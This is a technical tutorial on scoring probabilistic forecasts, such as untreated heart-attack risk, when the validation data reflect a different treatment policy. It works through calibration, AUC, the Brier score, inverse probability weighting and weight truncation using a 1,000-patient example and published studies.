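# Scoring probabilistic forecasts on data from a different policy: calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

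## Why a good forecast can look bad on the available data

A probabilistic forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event, such as rain tomorrow, a loan default, or a heart attack within ten years. Since 1950, statisticians have developed a range of scores for testing these forecasts against outcomes. The test is fairly simple for rain, because nobody who reads the forecast can change the weather. In medicine, criminal justice or child protection, people usually use the forecast to decide what to do, and their actions change the outcome.

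A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, needs to know the patient's risk of a heart attack without it. A clean test of a forecast of that risk would need a large group of patients who all went without statins. The available data are usually clinic records, in which doctors prescribed statins to many patients, often the ones they worried about most, and so prevented some of the heart attacks. On those records, a forecast that got every untreated risk exactly right would appear to overestimate the risk.

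The *target policy* is the rule for treatment or action under which the forecast should hold (here, "no statins"). The *observed policy* is how people actually decided on treatment in the *validation data*, the cases used to test the forecast but not to build it. A good forecast can look bad when these two policies differ.

### The ordinary scores

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 measures for forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes. Most work on changed policies needs only a few of them.

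*Calibration* is agreement between forecast probabilities and outcome frequencies. The simplest check concerns only the average and is usually summarized by the *O:E ratio*, the observed outcome frequency divided by the mean forecast. A ratio of 1 means average calibration is perfect, and a ratio below 1 means the forecasts were too high on average. A stricter check is whether, for example, about a fifth of the people with forecasts near 0.2 had the event.

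*Discrimination* is how well the forecasts rank patients who had the event above patients who did not. It is usually measured by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who did not, counting ties as half. Random forecasts have an expected AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, the *c-index* is the same as the AUC, but it can also be used for data on the time until an event. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so dividing every forecast by 100 would not change it.

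A forecast can do well on either discrimination or calibration and badly on the other. Van Calster and colleagues evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on data from 894 women. Its discrimination was very good, with an AUC of 0.91, but its O:E ratio was 1.23, so there were 23 per cent more malignant tumours than the forecasts implied.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. It reflects calibration and discrimination together. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, in 1950. The modern word for such a score is *proper*: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they actually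 believe. It is *strictly* proper if no other statement does as well. (Some authors turn the scale round so that higher is better, as Gneiting and Raftery do in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005).)

The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If the true chance of the event is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

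The term q(1 − q) is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so only the honest probability, p = q, minimises the expected score.

Here, q is the chance of the event under the conditions that produced the outcomes in the data, which may differ from the conditions the forecaster had in mind.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

The standard notation for this uses *potential outcomes*. A potential outcome is what would happen to a case under a given action, whether or not anyone took that action. Y⁰ is a patient's outcome without treatment, and Y¹ is the same patient's outcome with it. Both are well defined, but the records contain only the one for the action taken, which we call Y.

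A Brier score for untreated risk should average (p − Y⁰)² over all the validation cases. This average is the *target performance*, the score the forecast would get if every validation case had followed the target policy. Standard software instead averages (p − Y)², where Y is the outcome that happened, and this gives the *uncorrected score*. The O:E ratio and the AUC also have target and uncorrected versions.

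Papers usually call target performance "counterfactual performance", as Keogh and van Geloven do in *Prediction under interventions* (2023). They cite a review of 13 studies that made predictions under stated treatments. None of the studies assessed how well those predictions performed, presumably in part because the data contain nothing to compare the prediction with for some patients.

Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, stress that target performance makes sense for any forecast, including one with the wrong mathematical form or one intended for a different policy. An evaluator can therefore use the same test for a mediocre old risk score and a careful new one.

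### A thousand patients

An example small enough to check by hand shows how badly the uncorrected score can mislead.

Of 1,000 patients, 600 have a risk of 0.10 without treatment and 400 have a risk of 0.40. Treatment halves a patient's risk. Doctors treated 100 of the low-risk patients and 300 of the high-risk ones. The target policy is to treat nobody, and the forecast matches each patient's untreated risk exactly. The counts below are expected counts, and a real sample would vary around them.

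| Patients | Number | Untreated risk | Number treated | Events under the observed policy | Events if nobody were treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 600 | 0.10 | 100 | 50 + 5 = 55 | 60 |
| High-risk | 400 | 0.40 | 300 | 40 + 60 = 100 | 160 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.22 | 400 | 155 | 220 |

The forecasts add up to 220 events and the records show 155, so the O:E ratio is 0.70. The gap is widest for high-risk patients, with a forecast of 0.40 and an observed frequency of 0.25. Where the forecast is 0.10, the observed frequency is 0.092. An analyst who ignored treatment would wrongly conclude from these records that the forecast overstates risk by a wide margin, and would probably also wrongly locate the fault in the forecasts for high-risk patients.

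Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, advise against scaling the forecasts down until they fit the data, because this also hides any real faults in the forecasts. Here the forecasts have no faults, so scaling them down would replace correct estimates of untreated risk with wrong ones.

Another forecaster has learned from the hospital's own records and predicts risk under existing care. It assigns a risk of 0.092 (55 in 600) to the low-risk patients and 0.25 (100 in 400) to the high-risk ones. The scores are as follows.

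| Forecast | Outcomes used | O:E ratio | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated risk (0.10, 0.40) | Observed policy | 0.70 | 0.645 | 0.134 |
| Existing care (0.092, 0.25) | Observed policy | 1.00 | 0.645 | 0.125 |
| Untreated risk (0.10, 0.40) | Nobody treated | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.150 |
| Existing care (0.092, 0.25) | Nobody treated | 1.42 | 0.710 | 0.159 |

On the outcomes the hospital has, the rival forecast has a better Brier score by 0.009 and perfect average calibration. If nobody were treated, its score would be worse by the same amount and it would badly understate risk. Anyone choosing by the uncorrected score would pick the wrong forecast, and more data would make them more confident in that choice.

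The reversal follows from the formula above and is not a flaw in the Brier score. For the high-risk patients, q is 0.25 under the observed policy, so the penalty is 0.15² for a forecast of 0.40 and zero for a forecast of 0.25. Under the target policy q is 0.40, and the penalties are reversed. The score is proper in both cases, so the forecast that matches the source of the outcomes scores better. Propriety discourages forecasters from reporting probabilities other than the ones they believe, but it does not correct for outcomes that come from the wrong policy.

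The level of the Brier score can also mislead. The correct forecast of untreated risk scores 0.150 with nobody treated and 0.134 on the observed outcomes. Lower scores are better, so the forecast looks better on the observed outcomes, but only because events are rarer there and the outcomes are therefore less uncertain. A common adjustment is the scaled Brier score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's Brier score to the score from giving everyone the average frequency. On that scale, the correct forecast gets 0.13 with nobody treated and about −0.02 on the observed outcomes, which makes it look slightly worse than giving everyone the average frequency.

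The AUC drops too, from 0.710 to 0.645, because treatment lowered the high-risk patients' risk, bringing it closer to that of the low-risk patients. Under either policy, both forecasts have the same AUC because they rank the patients in the same order.

The choice of forecast can affect how many patients have events. Suppose the hospital treats everyone whose predicted untreated risk is above 0.30. With the correct forecast, it treats all 400 high-risk patients and can expect 60 + 80 = 140 events. With the rival forecast, nobody's predicted risk is above 0.30, so the hospital treats nobody and can expect 220 events, compared with 155 before it used a forecast.

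*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar near miss with a model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Its makers hoped it would identify patients who could safely stay at home. The model predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma, because those in the records had done well, but they had done well because hospitals had often given them intensive care.

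If the hospital adopts the correct forecast and treats all the high-risk patients, continued monitoring will show the AUC falling to 0.60. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this result for two groups of patients. If nobody was treated before and a clinic starts giving the high-risk group an effective treatment, the AUC goes down, so in that setting the drop is a sign that patients are benefiting.

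### How large the error gets

Pajouheshnia and colleagues simulated data sets of 1,000 people in which a fifth would have the event without treatment. Half of the people got a treatment that halved the odds of the event, and those at higher risk were more likely to get it. A correctly specified model of untreated risk had an O:E ratio of 1.00 and a c-index of 0.67 on untreated people. When the researchers ignored treatment, the O:E ratio fell to 0.76 and the c-index to 0.63.

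The size of the error depends on how many people get treatment and how well it works. When three quarters of people received a treatment that cut the odds by 70 per cent, the O:E ratio fell to 0.49. When a quarter received one that cut the odds by 20 per cent, the ratio was 0.96, an error few analysts would notice. When treatment was allocated at random, the ratio was still only 0.79, though the c-index was almost unchanged at 0.66. Selective treatment therefore increases the error, but effective treatment can push the observed rate below the average forecast even without selection.

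In some real cases the effect is small. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* concerns the risk that prostate cancer would spread if no patient had his prostate removed. Updating an existing model to suit that scenario improved its performance only marginally. According to the study, the difference should be larger where treatment is more strongly linked to the outcome.

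The worse forecast can also score better outside toy examples. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) simulated 100,000 cases and knew both potential outcomes for each. The treatment cut risk by nine tenths and went to 55 per cent of cases. A model trained on all the records looked better than a model of untreated risk when both were scored on observed outcomes, but it was worse when they were scored on the true untreated outcomes. The researchers found the same pattern in over 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where the "treatment" was opening an investigation. This second finding is weaker evidence because nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families otherwise, so the comparison rests on an estimate.

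Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Coston and colleagues imagine a school with a model that perfectly predicts who will fail an exam without a tutor. Tutoring always works, but it clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Some boys whom the model flagged then pass, and the model appears to raise more false alarms for boys than for girls. A fairness audit based on observed outcomes would count this difference against the model, although the tutoring schedule caused it. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) starts from the same concern in health care, where a model can appear to overestimate risk once its own predictions prompt treatment.

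### The target policy comes first

Which forecast is better depends on what it is for. A manager who wants to know how many beds to keep free next year, assuming doctors treat patients as they do now, should prefer the existing-care forecast and use the uncorrected score to judge it.

Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, show how far apart the answers can lie for one person. They used records of 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, of whom 749 later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, the ten-year risk of death is:

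- 59 to 62 per cent if nobody received transplants, depending on the method of estimation;
- about 43 per cent if transplants go on as in recent years;
- about 34 per cent for dying before a transplant arrives.

The exact figures matter little, because the model is deliberately crude (it uses age and type of dialysis) and the paper gives no uncertainty intervals. But a doctor could honestly give any of them to a patient who asks "what is my risk?" The 60 per cent forecast will look far too high when tested against deaths in the registry, for the same reason as in the 1,000 patients.

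Researchers often make this choice without noticing. Van Geloven and colleagues looked at 16 published models of death on dialysis. For five, the researchers stopped counting patients at transplant, which amounts to forecasting deaths if no one received a transplant, but they did not explain this. For three, they counted deaths after transplant, and for another three they excluded transplanted patients altogether. For the remaining five, they did not report what they had done. Van Geloven and colleagues object that researchers treated a decision about what the forecast means as a technical detail of the analysis, and they seem right.

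The same confusion affects QRISK3, which British doctors use to estimate the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* reports that national guidance is to consider a statin for anyone whose QRISK estimate is above 10 per cent. That rule requires the risk without a statin. But the developers ignored statins that people started during follow-up, so QRISK3 estimates risk under the prescribing habits of the period. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, use the term *treatment drop-in* for treatment that begins after the forecast but before the outcome. An evaluator who scores QRISK3 on similar records may well find excellent calibration, but that finding would not bear on the decision about statins.

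A target policy can be "treat nobody", "treat everybody from today", or a rule that depends on how a patient's condition develops. It is important to state the policy before opening the data, because it determines which outcomes the forecast should be compared with.

### Three assumptions

When the target policy is the observed policy, the records contain the outcomes the evaluator needs. Otherwise the evaluator has to infer some of them, either by giving extra weight to certain patients or by modelling the missing outcomes. Both methods rely on the three usual assumptions of causal inference.

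*Consistency* means that a person's recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the action they took. It fails if one person's treatment affects another's outcome, as with vaccines, or if the records group different versions of a treatment under one label. Boyer and colleagues think such hidden versions are especially likely in data that a health system collected for other reasons.

*Exchangeability* means that, given the recorded facts, the action taken is unrelated to the potential outcomes. In the example, it requires that the 300 high-risk patients who were treated were no sicker than the 100 who were not. If doctors had chosen the frailest patients for treatment based on a sign they didn't record, that sign would be a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded factor that affects both the action taken and the outcome. The outcomes of the 100 untreated patients would then poorly indicate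 what would have happened to the other 300 without treatment.

Van Geloven and colleagues (2024) give an example from a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk. For a certain woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11 per cent. If only the medication entry is changed to "no", the prediction falls to 8 per cent. The difference is probably due to a history of high blood pressure among people on the medication, which the model left out, rather than to harm from the medication, so it is not a reason for her to stop taking it.

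The data cannot confirm exchangeability, because the outcomes needed to test it were never observed. The best evidence is knowledge of how people made the decisions. Coston and colleagues defend exchangeability in the hotline data by arguing that the records hold most of the information the call screeners had. Boyer and colleagues point out that an evaluator can use many variables to make exchangeability plausible while testing a forecast that needs only a few of them at the bedside.

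*Positivity* means that every kind of case had some chance of following the target policy. The example satisfies it, since 100 of the 400 high-risk patients went untreated. If the doctors had treated all 400, the records would contain no information about untreated high-risk patients, and we could not tell from them whether 0.40 was right. Coston and colleagues suggest setting aside cases in which the decision was nearly certain because, they reason, nobody needs a forecast for those. That is sensible as long as the decision stays certain under the new policy.

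An evaluator can partly check positivity, but not exchangeability, from the data by looking for kinds of patient whom doctors always treated. Adding more facts about patients to make exchangeability believable makes positivity more likely to fail, because each fact splits the patients into smaller groups, and eventually one of those groups has no untreated members.

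## Theory of reweighting the validation data

Of the thousand patients, 600 were untreated, and only their outcomes are direct evidence of untreated risk. This group has 500 low-risk and 100 high-risk patients, whereas the full thousand has 600 low-risk and 400 high-risk patients. Reweighting restores the full group's proportions by counting each untreated low-risk patient as 600/500 = 1.2 patients and each untreated high-risk patient as 400/100 = 4. Each untreated high-risk patient therefore counts for themselves and for three similar patients whom the doctors treated.

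Each weight is one over the probability that a patient in that group went untreated. That probability was 5/6 for low-risk patients and 1/4 for high-risk patients, so the weights are 6/5 and 4. The *propensity* is the probability, given the recorded facts, that a case received a given action. *Inverse probability weighting* weights each case that followed the target policy by one over its probability of doing so, and drops the rest.

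Pajouheshnia and colleagues give a method for real data, where patients do not fall into two neat groups. The evaluator fits a logistic regression of treatment on the recorded variables and uses it to calculate each patient's probability of treatment, p. Each untreated patient gets a weight of 1/(1 − p). Finally, the evaluator removes the treated patients and computes weighted versions of the usual scores.

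### Why the weighted average equals the target score

Let A be the action a case received, a the action under the target policy, and X the recorded facts. The forecast p is calculated from X. A *loss* L(Y, p) is any penalty that depends on the outcome and the forecast, such as the Brier score's (p − Y)². The indicator I(A = a) is 1 if the case received action a and 0 if it did not, and e(X) is the propensity P(A = a | X). The claim is that

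E[ I(A = a) / e(X) × L(Y, p) ] = E[ L(Yᵃ, p) ].

Everything on the left-hand side is in the records or can be estimated from them, and the right-hand side is the target performance. The proof has four steps.

1. The indicator removes every case that did not receive action a. For the remaining cases, *consistency* makes the recorded outcome Y equal to the potential outcome Yᵃ, so Yᵃ can replace Y on the left.
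2. Take the average among cases with the same X first, and then over all values of X. Among cases with the same X, both e(X) and p are constants, so the left side becomes E[ E{ I(A = a) × L(Yᵃ, p) | X } / e(X) ]. Dividing by e(X) is legitimate only if it is above zero for every kind of case, which is *positivity*.
3. By *exchangeability*, the action is unrelated to the potential outcome among cases with the same X. The average of the product is therefore the product of the averages, e(X) × E{ L(Yᵃ, p) | X }.
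4. The two copies of e(X) cancel, which leaves E[ E{ L(Yᵃ, p) | X } ], and this is E[ L(Yᵃ, p) ].

Boyer and colleagues prove this for any loss function. Step 3 is the fragile one, because a hidden confounder would invalidate it and could not be detected from the data.

A failure of positivity is easier to notice. Suppose the doctors had treated all 400 high-risk patients. The weighted losses would then come only from the low-risk group and add up to 54. Dividing by 1,000 gives a Brier score of 0.054, and dividing by the total weight of 600 gives 0.090. Both are too low, since the correct score is 0.150. A way to check for this is to average the weights over all the validation cases, counting zero for those who left the target policy. The average should be about 1, but here it would be 0.6.

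The four steps require only that the forecast be a function of the recorded facts and that the evaluator fix it before looking at these outcomes. The forecast doesn't have to be accurate. For example, the existing-care forecast is wrong about untreated risk, but weighting the 600 untreated patients still recovers the target O:E ratio of 1.42 and Brier score of 0.159.

### Target policies that involve chance

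"Treat nobody" gives every patient the same action. A health service might instead want to know how a forecast would do if half of all patients got the drug, perhaps because supplies are short. Boyer and colleagues suggest such random policies as approximations to what happens when guidelines or prescribing habits change. The weight then becomes a ratio:

probability of the recorded action under the target policy ÷ probability of that action under the observed policy.

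Both probabilities can depend on X. If the target policy always chooses action a, the numerator is 1 for cases that received a and 0 for the others, so the weight is the same as the earlier one. If the target policy is the observed policy, every weight is 1 and the weighted score equals the uncorrected score.

If half of the thousand patients were to get treatment regardless of risk, the weights would be:

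| Patients | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.5 ÷ 5/6 = 0.6 | 0.5 ÷ 1/6 = 3 |
| High-risk | 0.5 ÷ 1/4 = 2 | 0.5 ÷ 3/4 = 0.67 |

Applying these weights to the recorded events gives 50 × 0.6 + 5 × 3 + 40 × 2 + 60 × 0.67 = 165. Calculating directly from the risks gives the same total, with 45 events among the low-risk patients and 120 among the high-risk ones. No patient gets a weight of zero this time, because the target policy sometimes chooses each action.

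The formula also covers rules that depend on the patient. Under the rule "treat everyone whose untreated risk is above 0.30", untreated low-risk patients get a weight of 1.2, treated high-risk patients get 1.33, and the other two groups get zero. The expected count is 60 + 80 = 140 events, as before. If treatment is decided again at every visit, the weights have to change over time.

### Dividing by the total weight

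An evaluator can divide the sum of the weighted losses by the number of validation cases or by the sum of the weights. The second version is called *self-normalised*. The two versions agree for the thousand patients because the weights add up to exactly 1,000. They would differ if the evaluator based the weights on prior knowledge of the doctors' habits and the sample differed slightly from those habits by chance.

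Suppose each high-risk patient had a one in four chance of going untreated, but 110 of the 400 went untreated instead of the expected 100. Giving each of the 110 a weight of 4 brings the total weight to 1,040. Dividing the weighted losses by 1,000 gives a Brier score of 0.160, and dividing by 1,040 gives 0.153. A third option is to replace the known probability with the sample frequency, 110 in 400. This lowers the weight to 3.64, returns the total to 1,000 and gives a score of 0.150. An estimated propensity can therefore work better than the true one, because it also corrects for chance imbalances in the sample.

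Self-normalising introduces a small bias, because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is itself biased (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018, *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*). The bias typically shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size, faster than the random error, so it matters mainly in small samples. But a self-normalised Brier score is a weighted average, so it cannot go above 1, as the unnormalised score can when a few weights are very large.

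### Weighting each measure

The identity applies directly to the *Brier score*, with (p − Y)² as the loss. After weighting, the untreated low-risk patients contribute 600 × 0.09 = 54 to the total loss and the untreated high-risk patients contribute 400 × 0.24 = 96, so the score is 150/1,000 = 0.150.

For the *O:E ratio*, only the numerator needs weights. With Y itself as the "loss", the identity estimates how often the event would happen under the target policy, here (50 × 1.2 + 40 × 4)/1,000 = 0.22. The denominator is the plain average of the forecasts over all 1,000 patients, as in Keogh and van Geloven's version. It needs no weights because the evaluator can calculate a forecast for every patient, treated or untreated. The evaluator can also use these forecasts to check the weights, since the weighted average forecast among the untreated should be close to the plain average among everyone.

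The *calibration curve* plots event frequency under the target policy against the forecast. The identity also holds among cases with the same forecast, but two patients rarely have exactly the same forecast on a continuous scale. Keogh and van Geloven therefore divide the patients by forecast into equal groups, for example ten, and compare each group's weighted event frequency with its average forecast. Patients in the same group can have very different weights, because the weights may depend on information that the forecast doesn't use. Boyer and colleagues draw a smooth weighted curve in their application.

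*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) summarises a calibration curve by the mean, median and 90th percentile of its distance from the diagonal, where forecasts and frequencies agree. The existing-care forecast is 0.008 too low for the low-risk patients and 0.15 too low for the high-risk ones. The mean distance is 0.065 over all 1,000 patients but would be 0.032 over only the 600 untreated patients, so these summaries also require the full population or the weights.

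The *AUC* takes more work because it compares pairs of patients. For randomly chosen patients i and j, the target AUC is one average over pairs divided by another:

E[ I(pᵢ > pⱼ) × I(Yᵢᵃ = 1, Yⱼᵃ = 0) ] / E[ I(Yᵢᵃ = 1, Yⱼᵃ = 0) ],

with ties counted as half. A pair is usable only if both patients followed the target policy. If the decisions about them were independent, the probability of that is e(Xᵢ) × e(Xⱼ), so each pair carries the product of the two patients' weights. (Independence is not automatic. Two patients competing for the same donor liver would violate it.)

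The 600 untreated patients include 90 with the event and 510 without, which makes 45,900 pairs.

| Patient with the event | Patient without the event | Pairs | Weight per pair | Weighted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Low-risk | 18,000 | 4.8 | 86,400 |
| Low-risk | Low-risk | 22,500 | 1.44 | 32,400 |
| High-risk | High-risk | 2,400 | 16 | 38,400 |
| Low-risk | High-risk | 3,000 | 4.8 | 14,400 |

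The forecast ranks the pairs in the top row correctly, ties those in the next two rows and misranks those in the bottom row. With ties counted as half, the weighted AUC is (86,400 + 35,400)/171,600 = 0.710, which is the target value.

Multiplying the two patients' weights in each pair makes the AUC more sensitive to large weights. Pairs of two high-risk patients make up 5 per cent of the usable pairs but carry 22 per cent of the weight. Positivity also has to hold for pairs. Boyer and colleagues add the condition that a pair drawn under the target policy must have some chance of containing one patient with the event and one without. If the doctors had treated all the high-risk patients, every remaining pair would be a tie and the AUC would be 0.5, however well the forecast separates the two groups.

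### Why leaving out the treated patients is not enough

A simpler remedy is to drop the treated patients and score the rest without weights, which gives the *subset score*. For the correct forecast of untreated risk, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | O:E ratio | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, all 1,000 patients | 0.70 | 0.134 | 0.645 |
| Subset, 600 untreated patients | 1.00 | 0.115 | 0.663 |
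| Weighted, 600 untreated patients | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.710 |
| Target, nobody treated | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.710 |

The untreated subset gives the correct calibration because the forecast is right within each risk group. Among untreated patients, 10% of the low-risk group and 40% of the high-risk group had the event, as forecast, so forecasts and outcomes agree in any mixture of the two groups.

The Brier score depends on the mix of low-risk and high-risk patients even when the forecast is perfect. The uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, q(1 − q), is 0.09 for a low-risk patient and 0.24 for a high-risk one. High-risk patients make up 40 per cent of the population but only 17 per cent of the subset, so the subset is easier to forecast and the Brier score looks better than it would in the population. The AUC looks worse because the subset has fewer high-risk patients to tell apart from the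 low-risk ones.

Pajouheshnia and colleagues warn against relying heavily on calibration in the subset, since it provides little evidence about high-risk patients, most of whom the evaluator has discarded. Calibration in the subset is also a reliable guide only when the forecast is correct. For the existing-care forecast, the O:E ratio is 1.27 in the subset, but the true ratio is 1.42. The correct forecast still has the better Brier score in the subset (0.115 versus 0.119), but the gap is less than half its true size.

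Other fields encountered this problem earlier and call it *covariate shift*: the mix of cases differs between the data and the intended use, but the outcome depends on the recorded facts in the same way. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) illustrates it with artificial data in which cases with large values of X are both harder to predict and more common in the target population. The mean squared error is 0.47 in the source data and 0.74 in the target population.

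The standard correction is to weight each case by how common its X is in the target population divided by how common it is in the data. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) applied this to fitting models and connected it to sample surveys, where statisticians were already weighting respondents to match a population. It found that this ratio is the best weight in large samples when the model has the wrong form, but that equal weights are best when the form is right. Similarly, the subset's O:E ratio was misleading only for the wrong forecast.

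In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) extended the weights from fitting to testing. Cross-validation repeatedly tests a model on parts of the data held back from fitting, and they weighted the losses on those parts. Their proof, like the one above, works for any loss and any model. In one simulation, they fitted straight lines to a curve and tested them in a region with little training data. The average test error was 0.077 when they used weighted cross-validation to choose how to fit the line, and 0.356 when they used ordinary cross-validation.

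If exchangeability holds, scoring forecasts on untreated patients is a covariate shift problem. Low-risk patients make up 60 per cent of the population and 83 per cent of the untreated, and dividing the first share by the second gives 0.72. For high-risk patients the shares are 40 and 17 per cent, which gives 2.4. These ratios are the weights 1.2 and 4 multiplied by 0.6, the overall share untreated. The factor of 0.6 cancels when the weighted sum of scores is divided by the total weight.

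### What belongs in the propensity model

The X in the proof must include everything needed for exchangeability, which may be much more than the forecast uses. For example, a forecast that gives all thousand patients a risk of 0.22 is calibrated on average for untreated risk. It has no inputs, so weights based only on its inputs would be the same for every untreated patient. The event frequency among these 600 patients is 0.15, so the O:E ratio would be 0.68. Weights based on the risk groups restore the ratio to 1.00, even though the forecast doesn't use the groups.

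The same thing can reverse a comparison between two forecasts, as van Egeraat, Keogh and van Geloven show in *ipeval*, a guide to a software package that computes these weighted scores. They simulate patients with a characteristic that raises risk and makes treatment more likely. Neither forecast uses this characteristic. The "naive" forecast is fitted directly to the records and predicts higher risk with treatment, because treated patients were worse off to begin with, so a doctor who believed it would treat nobody. The "causal" forecast is fitted with weights and correctly predicts that treatment lowers risk.

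They scored both forecasts on 10,000 new simulated patients, using the omitted characteristic to calculate the weights.

| Scoring | Forecast | AUC | Brier score | O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Naive | 0.764 | 0.197 | 1.00 |
| Uncorrected | Causal | 0.739 | 0.208 | 0.98 |
| Weighted, nobody treated | Naive | 0.755 | 0.208 | 1.25 |
| Weighted, nobody treated | Causal | 0.755 | 0.194 | 1.01 |
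| Weighted, everybody treated | Naive | 0.760 | 0.208 | 0.81 |
| Weighted, everybody treated | Causal | 0.760 | 0.196 | 0.97 |

The naive forecast does better in all three uncorrected comparisons, but does worse on calibration and the Brier score under both target policies. Its AUC advantage came from using treatment as a stand-in for the omitted characteristic, so the advantage disappears once everyone has the same treatment. Both forecasts then rank patients identically, by the one remaining predictor.

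Keogh and van Geloven stress that the evaluator must fit the propensity model in the validation data, even if the forecast's developers published their own. The weights have to correct for the treatment decisions that produced these records. Suppose the developers' hospital had treated half of its patients at random. Its propensity model would give every untreated patient a weight of 2, and with equal weights the self-normalised Brier score would be 0.115, the same as the subset score.

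Besides the three causal assumptions, weighting requires the fitted model to be correct. An evaluator with two risk groups can get the weights by counting, but with thirty variables someone has to choose a form for the model, and a wrong choice biases the weights. Boyer and colleagues think weighting may be better when the evaluator knows a lot about how people made the treatment decisions or when the outcome is very rare. Modelling the outcomes may suit cases where the outcomes are better understood.

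### Effective sample size

Weighted scores are usually noisier than the number of patients suggests, because a few patients can carry much of the total. The usual summary is the *effective sample size*,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of cases. For the 600 untreated patients, it is 1,000² / (500 × 1.2² + 100 × 4²) = 1,000,000/2,320 ≈ 431. The weighted sample is therefore about as informative as 431 patients drawn directly from a population in which nobody was treated.

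This is only a rule of thumb. Elvira and colleagues worked through the approximations behind it and doubt that it is even a reasonable one, in particular because the formula ignores which quantity the weights are used to average. For the thousand patients, the precision does depend on the quantity. Direct calculation of the sampling variances shows that the weighted event frequency is about as precise as it would be with 365 patients from the target population. The weighted Brier score is about as precise as it would be with 704, which is more than the number of untreated patients.

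The difference comes from the 100 high-risk patients, who carry 40 per cent of the weight. Their outcomes are very uncertain, so they add a lot of noise to the event frequency. But their squared errors are 0.36 or 0.16, which are fairly close together, so they add little noise to the Brier score. Most of the noise in the Brier score comes from the low-risk patients, whose squared errors are 0.81 or 0.01, and the subset has many of them.

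Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, compare several alternatives. One of them, the total weight divided by the largest weight, gives 250 here. In two simulated settings, they found that formulas that penalize large weights more than the usual one does came closer to the theoretical definition. But no formula based only on the weights could produce both 365 and 704. It therefore seems best to use the effective sample size as a warning and to calculate a standard error for each score. For the weighted O:E ratio of 1.00, the standard error is roughly 0.10, compared with 0.06 if all thousand patients had gone untreated.

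### Truncating the weights

Weights can be much larger than 4. A patient with a 1 in 200 chance of following the target policy gets a weight of 200, and one such patient can change the score substantially. Small propensities are also hard to estimate, and even errors that average to zero make the weights too large on average. If the true propensity is 0.02, the weight should be 50, but estimates of 0.01 and 0.03 give weights of 100 and 33, which average 67. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) derives this upward bias for data in which an algorithm decides what each user sees.

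The common remedy is *truncation*, which replaces every weight above a chosen cap with the cap. The table shows how different caps would affect the evaluation of the correct forecast in the thousand patients, with each weighted sum divided by the total weight.

| Largest weight allowed | Effective sample size | High-risk share after weighting | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 571 | 25% | 0.128 | 0.695 |
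| 3 | 500 | 33% | 0.140 | 0.708 |
| 4 (no cap) | 431 | 40% | 0.150 | 0.710 |

Lowering the cap raises the effective sample size and moves the scores towards those of the unweighted subset. With a cap of 2, the estimated event frequency is 0.175, so a correct forecast averaging 0.22 again appears to overestimate risk. The Brier score is off by almost three times the standard error it had without a cap. Truncation would do more harm than good here, even though the larger effective sample size suggests an improvement.

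When the weights are more extreme, capping them can reduce variance enough to justify the bias it adds. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) gives a bound on this bias that depends on how much weight lies beyond the cap. The bias vanishes in large samples if the cap rises with the sample size. *Investigating Targeting Strategies and Truncation in TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect* (2026) finds a compatible pattern in simulations of treatment effects, where heavier truncation tends to work best in small samples and lighter truncation in large ones.

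Other simulations give less support for capping the weights. *Inverse-intensity weighted generalized estimating equations with irregularly measured longitudinal data* (2025) reports that capping introduced bias in every configuration and tended to make confidence intervals miss the true value more often, although it did as well or better in some of the most extreme settings. These studies estimated treatment effects or regression coefficients, so the caps that worked best in them may not suit a Brier score, and are even less likely to suit an AUC, which uses products of weights.

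A fixed cap on the weights offers limited protection. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) keeps propensities between 0.025 and 0.975, which limits each weight to 40, but notes that a few cases can still dominate. The rule changed nothing in the paper's data on 1,566 people, because every estimated propensity was already within the limits.

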